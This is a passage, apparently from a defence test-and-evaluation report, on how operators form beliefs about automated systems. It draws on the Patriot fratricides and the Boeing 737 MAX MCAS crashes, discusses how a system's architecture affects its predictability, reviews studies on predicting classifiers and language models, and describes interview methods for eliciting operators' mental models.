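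The crews' false belief was broader. They thought the system was reliable enough to trust without question. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and had them use it largely automatically. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. An Army board of inquiry also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew could pass by carrying out the procedure correctly, even if its members could not tell when the software was wrong.

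Experience would not have corrected the Patriot crews' beliefs about the software. The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If 60 units made three million such observations and the software misclassified one in a million (an invented rate), it would make three dangerous errors in the war. But each unit would make only 50,000 observations, so about 95% of units would never see an error (0.999999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and their crews would have good reason, from what they had seen, to think the software was always right.

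Testers already had evidence that could have exposed the crews' belief. Patriot units identify friendly aircraft partly through a radio system called Mode IV, which sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft should answer with a coded reply. Mode IV performed very poorly in the war, and the Defense Science Board's task force noted that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. The task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to Hawley, operational tests after 1991 had also produced some of the same kinds of incident.

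The people who specified and bought the system are partly responsible. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as an example of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. The Army adopted Safeguard's logic for Patriot without thinking hard enough about how the two missions differed. Hawley adds that the Pentagon usually leaves most of the serious evaluation until a system is nearly complete, when it is too late to change much.

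The accidents had several causes besides false beliefs. Identification equipment failed, a radar suffered interference, and poor communication links left a battery with little information from other air defence systems. The task force often lacked the data to determine exact causes. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas. Better-informed crews might still have failed. One general described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are bad at that kind of monitoring even when they understand the system.

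### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, and this made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS read that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

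The version of MCAS that Boeing first developed worked only at higher speeds, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of who knew about the redesign. Two senior managers approved it on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the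 committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

Boeing had reasons to play MCAS down. In 2013 its staff agreed to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX.

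Boeing replies that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the expanded MCAS in flight tests. The FAA could still have failed to understand it. A review by several countries' aviation authorities, quoted by the House committee, found that the information had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to cover low speeds. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

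The most consequential false belief was Boeing's assumption that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. In November 2012, two of Boeing's test pilots tested this in a simulator. One, with help from a colleague, took about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it, and Boeing said no rule had required it to.

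Two pilots are a tiny sample, but the assumption was strong. If 99% of pilots would respond in time, the chance that at least one of the two wouldn't would be only about 2%. The test was also easier than a real failure. It came before MCAS was redesigned, and Boeing never evaluated how pilots would cope with the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column and false airspeed and altitude readings. A better test would have used the redesigned MCAS, a failed sensor and airline pilots who knew only what was in the manual. It would also have needed independent testers. According to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again.

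Other people involved also had false beliefs or gaps in their knowledge. The first two columns of the table are based on the House committee's evidence, and the last column gives a check that could have exposed each problem.

| Who | False belief or gap | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A Boeing engineer, answering a colleague in June 2016 | MCAS would shut down at once if the sensor data were faulty | A simulator run with one sensor stuck at a high reading |
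| Boeing engineers and test pilots | Repeated activation was no worse than a single one | The same run, continued past the second activation |
| The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign | Did not know that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had defeated a test pilot | Asking him to predict what a sensor failure would do before he signed |
| The FAA official who approved the manual change | Did not know that MCAS had become more powerful | Asking him at what speeds it could activate |
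| Lion Air pilots who relied on the manual | An alert would tell them if the two sensors disagreed | A check of the alert on a delivered aircraft; it did not work on over 80% of the fleet |
| Pilots generally | Nothing beyond the functions in their manual would move the stabiliser | Asking them to explain an unexpected nose-down movement |

After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move if the pilot did not respond to two activations of MCAS, the automated system that pushed the plane's nose down.

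Correcting all these beliefs would have been one way to prevent the crashes, but better engineering might have made that unnecessary. Boeing had already fitted a version of MCAS to a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Schedule pressure, the FAA's delegation of most certification work to Boeing and a badly repaired sensor on the Lion Air aircraft also contributed to the crashes. Ignorance of MCAS was only part of the problem for pilots. American and Southwest pilots learned of it after the first crash and before the second, although this does not establish what the Ethiopian crew understood about it.

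### Do these beliefs only look decisive in hindsight?

Investigators who already know the outcome of an accident can easily find someone who predicted it. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, a question the House committee's staff call "remarkably prophetic". The staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to search and knew what they were looking for. Engineers on a project of that size presumably also raise many concerns about problems that never cause an accident, and accident reports don't cover those concerns.

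Hindsight also makes it easy to blame whoever acted last. The Army's board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, since the crew believed they were shooting at a missile and had acted as the Army trained them to. Similarly, the Navy first blamed the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain after it collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* recounts that later investigations identified problems with the ship's navigation software.

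A false belief about a system does not make an accident likely on any given day. Pilots whose manual did not mention MCAS flew passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX for seventeen months before its first fatal crash, because their false belief became dangerous only when a sensor failed.

Still, some of the evidence was recorded before the accidents, so hindsight could not have shaped it. Boeing documented the ten-second response six years before the first crash, and Patriot's identification failures had appeared in exercises before the war. Hawley's warning is harder to check, because his 1992 paper went unpublished and the published version dates from 2005. A member of the Army's investigating team read the 1992 version and told him that it had predicted everything. Hawley himself is more modest, and thinks specialists can predict very well what kinds of error people will make with an automated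 system, but not when or how often.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down in the same way. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. He had probably never heard of MCAS, which supports Boeing's claim that a familiar procedure was enough. But the crew had not thought of the procedure themselves, which counts against the assumption that any crew would do so in four seconds. This is only one flight, and the third pilot had the advantage of not having to fly the plane.

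### Knowledge that did not reach the next group

After that flight, the captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches that had saved the aircraft. The crew who crashed in it the next morning never had that information. The same thing happened on a larger scale throughout both cases, with somebody usually knowing the relevant fact but not the people who had to act on it.

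Sometimes nobody thought it was their job to pass information on. Boeing did not disclose the slow response time from its simulator test because no rule required it to. When Boeing discovered in 2017 that the sensor alert did not work on most of its aircraft, it drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The company that supplied the software assumed the airlines knew.

People also heard warnings and did not change course. Exercises had shown that Patriot's identification equipment was unreliable, and Hawley had spoken directly to the people who designed the training, but the Army kept teaching crews to trust the system. On the MAX, engineers raised the risks of faulty sensor data and repeated activation with colleagues, who decided at a meeting in June 2016 that neither required a redesign. No one told the FAA about these concerns, so it could not challenge the decision.

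Out-of-date information is harder to spot because there is a record that someone sent it. In July 2014, nearly two years before MCAS was redesigned, Boeing gave Southwest a presentation with two slides on the system. They described MCAS as operating outside normal flight and moving the wheel that shows the stabiliser's position only slightly. Southwest did not pass this information to its pilots, and Boeing later had the references to MCAS removed from its documents. An auditor who asked in 2018 whether Boeing had ever told Southwest about MCAS would have heard "yes". Asking Southwest's staff how far MCAS could move the stabiliser would have revealed much more, because anyone relying on the slides would have described the old design.

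## Judging from the architecture how predictable a system can be

A better manual might have helped the Patriot and 737 MAX crews, but a manual helps less when the software's behaviour follows no pattern a person could learn. Testers can learn a good deal about how predictable a system is from its architecture, before they question any operators.

A system's architecture includes the model, the ordinary software around it, the way the system handles uncertainty, any limits on what it can do, and the division of work between software and people. In the invented school bus example, the model gave "rocket launcher" a score of 0.42 and "truck" 0.38, a fairly clear sign of uncertainty. A rule outside the model hid this by showing only the top label. A rule that showed the uncertainty would have made the same model easier to understand.

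CDAO's guidance of April 2024 goes further and says that no interface can make an unpredictable system understandable, since a display can only show people a pattern that the system's behaviour already has. This is a good reason to raise predictability at design review, while the developers can still change the system. The claim holds for systems that behave inconsistently, but it is too strong as a general rule. A system can also seem unpredictable because it follows a consistent rule that nobody has told its users, and an interface can do a lot to make that rule clear.

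### Rules, classifiers, limits and agents

The table compares four common architectures: hand-written rules like Patriot's, learned classifiers like the one that labels vehicles, runtime safety limits, and language-model agents. A runtime safety limit is a separate check, usually hand-written, that blocks or replaces any output that breaks the limit while a learned system is running. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, trained on a vast amount of text, chooses actions one at a time, such as searching a database or sending a message, and uses the result of each to choose the next.

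| Architecture | What a person can predict | What defeats prediction | Design choice that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Every response, given the rules, the mode and the inputs | Rules nobody passed on, rules that interact, false sensor readings | Few modes, with the current one always on the screen |
| Learned classifier | The possible outputs, and error rates in conditions somebody has measured | Unfamiliar inputs, errors with no visible pattern | An "uncertain" output, and a model whose errors cluster in recognisable conditions |
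| Learned system inside runtime safety limits | What the system as a whole will not do | Behaviour within the limits, false readings that feed the check | Limits on the thing that does the harm, in terms the user can observe |
| Language-model agent | The general aim, and which actions its permissions rule out | Long series of actions, uneven ability on similar tasks | Narrow permissions, and human approval for actions that nobody can undo |

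Patriot's tactical director misjudged what his own order would do, even though the system followed hand-written rules, which look entirely predictable from the design. A line on his screen reading "automatic: a ready launcher will fire" would have warned him.

Runtime limits let people predict the worst case without understanding the model. Suppose the video classifier's developers add a check that keeps any "rocket launcher" label within 300 metres of a school off the shared map until a second person confirms it. A commander can rely on that check as long as the list of schools is complete and the software correctly calculates where the camera is pointing. He still can't predict how the classifier will label a bus 400 metres from a school.

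A limit can also fail to cover the quantity that matters. The limit on each MCAS activation, for instance, did little to restrict how far repeated activations could move the stabiliser. Testers should find out what the user sees when a limit takes effect. If the software replaces a blocked label with the next-highest one, it will label the bus near the school a "truck", and it might do the same to a real launcher parked there. If it shows "withheld: confirm", the operator at least knows that a label was blocked.

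Limits matter most where nobody can intervene. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their role. Once such a system's mission starts, a commander may be able to predict with confidence only that the system will stay within its limits.

### What an "uncertain" output changes

Adding an "uncertain" output helps with the school bus case, but it also takes away something the operator used to know for certain.

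Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass, of which 950 are cars, trucks, tanks or launchers and 50 are something else, such as buses. The original classifier mislabels 30 of the 950 and necessarily all 50 of the others, which makes 80 wrong labels. The developers now have it display "uncertain" whenever the top score is below 0.80. It does so for 120 vehicles. In 22 of these cases the hidden label was a mistake about one of the four familiar types, in 35 the vehicle was of some other type, and in 63 the label would have been right. That leaves 880 labels on the screen, 23 of them wrong. The error rate among displayed labels has dropped from 8% to 2.6%, at the price of 120 checks. At two minutes each, those take four hours. (All these figures are invented.)

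Before the change, an operator who knew the four-label rule could predict with certainty that a bus would get one of the four labels. Now the operator should expect the system to answer "uncertain" for about seven buses in ten. The other 15 buses still get a label, with a high score. This can happen because the four scores must add up to 1, so if an unfamiliar vehicle looks nothing like a car, truck or tank, "launcher" may get nearly all of the total.

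An operator who often sees "uncertain" may trust the other labels too much, so testers should ask her what she concludes when the system doesn't show "uncertain", as well as when it does.

The choice of rule for abstaining matters as much as having a rule at all. With a threshold of 0.40, the classifier wouldn't abstain on the original bus, but it would if the rule were to abstain whenever the top two scores differ by less than 0.10. That second rule would fail on a bus that scored 0.55 and 0.30. Developers have to test the candidate rules on vehicles outside the four types, because testing only on familiar vehicles can't show how well the classifier abstains on unfamiliar ones.

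Scores can be useful for deciding when a system should abstain even if they aren't true probabilities. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' scores on individual cases were typically poorly calibrated, so events given a 90% chance might happen much more or less often than that. Yet on many tasks the models were more accurate where their scores were more extreme, which made the scores useful for deciding when to abstain. If the same is true of the classifier, the developers can use its scores to set a threshold, but they shouldn't show the operator a figure like "92%".

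### Error boundaries that people can learn

A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what makes that boundary easy to learn. In their game, objects of various shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. Paid online workers could accept Marvin's answer or click a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects for themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

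Each condition had 25 workers. Workers scored higher when one description covered all of Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, since workers had more patterns to consider.

One worker had to learn that Marvin was wrong about small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned about those too, and later slipped again on a red one. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45 and chose correctly after she had worked out that colour was irrelevant. Her early belief wasn't exactly false, but a tester who asked her only about red circles would have missed that it was too narrow.

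Consistency mattered even more than simplicity. When Marvin made errors only within the described group, on 100%, 85% or 70% of its objects, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time towards 100%. That share stayed close to 50% and barely improved when Marvin got 85% of the group wrong and also 15% of all other objects.

The payoffs may explain part of that. Accepting is worthwhile as long as Marvin's error rate is below 20%, because 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16, so the best policy in every condition was to compute inside the group and accept outside it. But accepting outside the group earned an average of only 1 cent when Marvin was wrong 15% of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was never wrong. Workers had less to gain from learning the pattern, so some of them may not have bothered.

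The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes the learning look better than it was. The workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well, whereas an operator watching a road may never find out whether the system identified a truck correctly. If people struggle with scattered errors even with instant feedback, operators are unlikely to learn the pattern of errors on the job. The evidence is still thin, though. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper from July, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

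Bansal and colleagues give several reasons why errors can look random. One, which an interface can fix, is that the model may respond to something the user can't see. Suppose the video classifier fails when a weak radio link forces the aircraft to compress its video, but the operator's screen smooths the picture so that she can't tell. To her, the errors follow no pattern. If the developers put a link-quality meter next to the label, she can see the pattern. Here an interface makes a seemingly unpredictable system understandable without changing the model, because the model's behaviour was already consistent.

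### Why complex software can be easier to predict than a simple rule

Complex software can be predictable. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person saw political posts that one algorithm had ranked very high or very low, with no explanation of how it worked. They practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback, and then made further predictions without feedback. Guessing would have been right half the time.

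The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions: it used a concept that came readily to mind (availability), the concept formed a single idea (compactness), and the algorithm applied it as a person would (alignment).

Five algorithms met all three conditions, and people predicted them correctly 85% of the time on average. The average for the other twenty was 54%, little better than a coin toss. The lowest result among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other twenty was 61.6%. In the statistical analysis, only meeting all three conditions made a reliable difference.

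Two of the five predictable algorithms were simple, ranking posts by number of likes or by date. The other three used large learned models to assess whether a post was severely toxic, factually presented or well written. No participant could have described how those models worked, but most people have some idea of what an insulting post looks like, and the models' assessments were close enough to that idea for the algorithms to be predictable.

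Some very simple algorithms failed, including one that counted words such as "I" and "we" and another that compared the number of commas with other punctuation. Hardly anyone thinks to look for commas in a political post. Participants looked for what they expected to matter, and 44% still thought an algorithm used likes, views and other signs of popularity when it ignored them. Another algorithm that failed subtracted twenty times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by views. Participants could see all three numbers on the screen, but the formula doesn't match any familiar idea. Ranking by likes with random noise added also failed, at slightly above 60%, even though likes are familiar.

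The comma algorithm followed a hidden rule that one sentence of instruction would probably have explained. The few participants who described their algorithm's rule completely correctly got 97.5% of predictions right, so people who knew a rule could usually apply it. For the noisy algorithm, no instruction would have told participants where the noise would fall. CDAO's claim about interfaces therefore holds for the noisy algorithm but probably not for the comma algorithm.

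People could also predict well with the wrong rule. One participant got 87% by putting the shorter post on top, although the algorithm was using the formula with likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked because length happened to correlate with the formula's scores in that set of posts. Similarly, an operator who thinks the classifier "looks for the long tube on the roof" may predict its labels just as well until a van with a ladder on its roof appears. Testers should therefore include cases where the likely wrong rules and the right one give different predictions.

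Applying the 85% figure to a defence system calls for some caution. The participants were ordinary Americans who judged unchanging algorithms in a single session of about twenty minutes. They compared posts from the extremes of the ranking, where the difference should be easiest to see. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met the conditions. One condition, that the algorithm applies a concept as people do, comes close to saying that people can predict an algorithm when it does what they would predict. This part of the theory is nearly true by definition, though the failures of the comma and pronoun algorithms do not follow from the definition.

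The more serious limit is that people predicted normal behaviour. Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting errors is a different task and often requires knowledge of the system's inner workings. In clear daylight, the video classifier would probably do well on their conditions, because a tank is a single, familiar concept and the classifier's labels mostly match people's judgements of what one looks like. So an operator will predict most of its labels and feel that she understands it, without knowing how it would label a bus.

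### How people guess what a language model can do

A classifier does one task, so testers can at least measure it on that task. Users of a language model constantly give it tasks nobody has tested it on, and they decide from its earlier successes whether to trust it with each one.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. The questions came from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. A statistical model fitted to the responses estimated that the average chance of a revision was higher after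 a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

The researchers then compared these expectations with what eight language models of the time could do. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let *b* be the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and let *α* be the weight on wrong answers. The person scores

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

which the researchers averaged over pairs of questions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Someone with a given *α* should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That means 50% when both kinds of mistake matter equally (*α* = 1), and 99% when it is 99 times as important to be right about the model's wrong answers (*α* = 99).

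GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models at the 50% threshold, scoring 0.569, but worst at the 99% threshold, scoring 0.379. The proposed explanation is that people become confident in a more capable model and extend that confidence to questions it can't answer. One model kept track of which footballer was playing where, then failed on an almost identical problem.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. The estimates are also based on only 500 sampled pairs of questions and on a statistical model's estimate of what people believe, and the systems tested are long out of date. The finding that people generalise from humans to software has held up better than the ranking of models.

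People seem to expect software to do worse on tasks that they find harder themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and the error could persist after they had seen many results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

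In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia asked people to make economic choices, for instance about risk, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. People's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. The paper describes this with a formula that comes to

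predicted choice = average human choice + *ρ* × (own choice − average) + *r* × (the AI's departure from the average).

A person with accurate beliefs has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose people invest $40 of $100 on average, the AI invests $70, and a cautious user would invest $20. With invented values of *ρ* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, she expects the AI to invest 40 + 0.3 × (20 − 40) + 0.5 × (70 − 40) = $49. She may then let the AI make a decision she would have kept for herself had she known it would invest $70. Participants with more experience of such software predicted no better, so testers shouldn't treat daily use as evidence of understanding.

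How poorly human difficulty predicts model performance depends on the task. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles from November, found that language models generally did better on items that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which no human judgment was correct, and the researchers found no single cause when they inspected these items. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found large differences in performance even between tasks based on the same dataset, so it recommends checking each task separately.

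Asking a model how hard a task is doesn't reliably predict whether it will succeed. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study built on a graduate economics exam, models rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding an irrelevant detail to a question did the most damage where the models were most confident.

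Users may be more forgiving of this unevenness than expected. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easy or hard tasks. People used it less after seeing more errors, but Anthis and colleagues were surprised to find that errors on easy tasks didn't put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study measured reliance, not how well people could predict the AI, but it suggests that an operator won't necessarily take a mistake on an easy task as a warning.

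There is some evidence that newer models are more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single underlying belief from a model's probability estimates and used it to predict the model's decisions. This worked much better for more capable models. However, it required a statistical procedure applied to many answers, which a commander can't carry out in his head. Greater consistency makes good predictions possible, but someone still has to discover the pattern and teach it.

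Agents are harder to predict because they act many times in a row. If a user could predict each action correctly 95% of the time, and the predictions were independent, she would predict all twenty actions in a series correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). She may not need to predict every action, since different sequences of actions can lead to the same result, but she does need to know which actions the agent might take.

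Suppose an agent reads the classifier's log and writes the commander a daily summary. If it can also edit the shared map and message other units, he has to wonder what it will change and whom it will message. The developers could instead limit it to reading the log and drafting text, and have ordinary software insert the vehicle counts. The commander still couldn't predict the wording, but he could predict that the counts would match the log and that no message would go out unless a person sent it.

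### Dividing the work between people and software

The architecture also includes how work is divided between the human and the AI, and the effects of that division are surprisingly hard to guess. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scans the roads ahead. A human or an AI has to classify each road as clear or not and choose the route. In the simulation, the AI is faster, but its performance varies a lot with terrain, while the human is slower and more consistent.

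The researchers compared many arrangements. In one, a human must approve the AI's classification. In another, the AI can override the human if it disagrees and its confidence is at least ten points higher. In others, the human chooses among several routes, vetoes one, or tells the AI to be cautious or bold. The researchers then varied the size of the map, the terrain and the density of the mines, and recorded travel times and mines hit.

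The arrangement, the environment and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects. Mixed arrangements didn't always land between the all-human and all-AI results, so testing only those two extremes wouldn't have shown the full range. Enlarging the map while keeping the AI, the density of mines and the confidence levels the same greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others. A commander who knows exactly how well the classifier performs could therefore still misjudge how well his unit will perform with it in a bigger area.

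The simulated humans follow rules that the researchers wrote. One trusts the AI more each time it is right and becomes abruptly more demanding after a mine explodes. Another becomes more "paranoid" the longer every road looks clear. These rules are plausible, but real soldiers may behave quite differently, so the simulation can't show which arrangement is best for a real unit. It still gives testers a reason to vary the surroundings as well as the software.

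It also shows that a policy may leave much of the operator's role undecided. "A human must have supervisory authority" is compatible with approving each action, vetoing some of them or choosing from a list, and each of these requires the operator to predict different things. For example, she has to foresee an action to veto it in time, whereas approving one means judging a proposal already in front of her.

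### What to ask at design review

The Department of Defense wants early testing to inform the people who write the concept of employment, which sets out how forces will use the system, as well as the developers. Before anyone builds a trial, testers can put these questions to both groups:

- What are all the possible outputs, and which one does the user see when the input fits none of them?
- What does the software do with the model's scores before anything reaches the screen?
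- In what conditions do errors cluster, and can the user recognise those conditions from what she can see?
- How often is the system wrong outside those conditions?
- What exactly does each safety limit measure, where does the measurement come from, and what does the user see when the limit takes effect?
- If an agent chooses its own actions, which ones can it not take, and does ordinary software enforce that or only an instruction to the model?
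- Who can stop or change an output, how long do they have, and does that still work with ten times as many vehicles?
- Which answers come from measurements, and which are guesses?

"We don't know" is a useful answer here, because testers will later need measured behaviour to check people's predictions against. "The operator will use her judgment" is a worrying answer to nearly all of these questions, because her judgment depends on the answers to the other questions. Testers should also note which answers could change when the developers retrain the model.

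The answers may point to a system that is easier to predict but less accurate, and then somebody has to choose between predictability and accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that version A of the classifier labels 95% of vehicles correctly and its errors follow no pattern that anyone has found. Version B labels 93% correctly, but 60 of its 70 errors per 1,000 vehicles occur among the 200 vehicles that pass at dusk. Assume that an operator has time to check 200 of every 1,000 vehicles and that a check catches every error.

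With version B, she checks the dusk vehicles and 10 wrong labels get through. With version A, she has to check vehicles at random, so she catches about 10 of the 50 errors and misses 40. The less accurate version is therefore better. But if she has no time for checks, 70 errors get through with version B and only 50 with version A. If she has time but doesn't know that version B's errors cluster at dusk, about 56 get through and version A is again better. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers make this kind of comparison, weighing a model's extra accuracy against the mistakes people will make because they can't tell when it is wrong.

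Predictability and performance don't always conflict. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, people could predict a large language model's judgments of writing quality far better than they could predict a count of commas. A more complex classifier that agreed with people more often might likewise be both more accurate and easier to predict. The two conflict when the more accurate system still makes errors that nobody can anticipate. Even without time for checks, the commander can use a known pattern of errors by forbidding the classifier's use at dusk. Version B then makes 10 errors on the remaining 800 vehicles and version A makes about 40, but he has to find another way to watch the road at dusk.

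## Finding out what people believe about the system

Testers learn what there is to know about the classifier from a design review, but they still have to find out what a particular operator believes about it. They can ask her what the system would do with particular vehicles and compare her answers with what it does. This works better than asking her how well she understands the system, because people are bad at judging their own understanding.

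Before the first interview, somebody who knows the system should write an expert description, a list of the facts the operator needs. A tester who writes it afterwards will be tempted to fit it to the answers. For the invented classifier it might contain five statements:

1. The software gives every vehicle one of four labels: car, truck, tank or rocket launcher.
2. It cannot decline to answer, so a bus gets one of those labels too.
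3. The screen does not show how close the scores were.
4. Errors are more common at dusk.
5. Rejecting a label on her own screen does not remove it from the shared map.

An engineer could easily add fifty more, but a fact belongs on the list only if one of the operator's decisions depends on it.

### Getting people to talk

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) lists eleven methods for eliciting a mental model and gives the strengths and weaknesses of most of them. The table covers the methods most useful here and adds ways each could give the operator a belief she didn't have before.

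| Method | What it reveals | What it costs | How it can plant a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview about concrete cases | What she expects and why, including beliefs nobody thought to ask about | A skilled interviewer and hours of transcription | "What does it do when it isn't sure?" implies that it does something |
| Thinking aloud | What she notices and infers as she works | A great deal of talk to analyse, and some of her attention | Pressing her for reasons may make her invent some |
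| Cued recall after a task | Why she acted as she did at a given moment | A recording, and a session soon afterwards | She knows how the case turned out and may adjust her story |
| Diagram or concept map | How she thinks the parts connect | Time to draw and to interpret | A template with a box marked "confidence check" |
| Sorting | Which cases she thinks are alike | Little time, but it says little about processes | Piles that the tester has already named |
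| Knowledge test | Whether she holds particular beliefs | Quick to mark, slow to write well | Answer options she would never have thought of |

An interview should start with a specific case because general questions are ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. An operator asked the same question about the classifier may likewise describe the buttons. The interviewer can instead ask about the last time she rejected a label: what the screen showed, what she thought the vehicle was, and what she would have expected to see if it had been a bus. The best follow-up is "How do you know?", because a belief picked up from older software needs a different remedy from one read in the manual.

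Thinking aloud captures people's beliefs closer to the moment of decision, but it can change how well they do the task. For that reason, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked only six of the forty people they supervised to think aloud. The method also captures only the beliefs that a task brings to mind. If no bus appears in the clips, an operator who thinks the software can abstain has no reason to say so.

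In cued recall, the tester replays a recording of the task and stops it to ask questions. *Measures for explainable AI* describes studies in which people watched a replay of a game between two software agents. The researchers paused it every few decisions and asked what an agent would do next. After the agent acted, they asked people to describe what it had done, explain their expectations, and say why it had not done something else. Asking for a prediction before showing the outcome is a good precaution, because hindsight could otherwise change what people say they expected.

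Drawing a diagram is a good way for people to show where they believe information goes in a system. If the operator draws an arrow from "I reject the label" to "launcher disappears from the map", she is wrong about the fifth statement, and an interviewer might never have thought to ask about it.

Sorting is quick but easy to spoil. Suppose the tester gives the operator twelve photographs of vehicles and asks her to group them by what the screen will show. If he sets out four piles in advance, he tells her that there are four labels, and adding a fifth for "no label" suggests that the software can abstain. He should let her make and name the piles herself.

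Two other methods on the list ask people to critique an explanation. In a "glitch detector" task, the tester includes an error in the explanation, such as "the software leaves the label off if none of the four types fits." An operator who doesn't notice the error may well already believe it, but she may also have just learned it from the explanation. In ShadowBox Lite, she lists the good and bad points of an explanation, then compares her list with an expert's. This is useful for training, but it should come at the end of a session because it can change what she believes.

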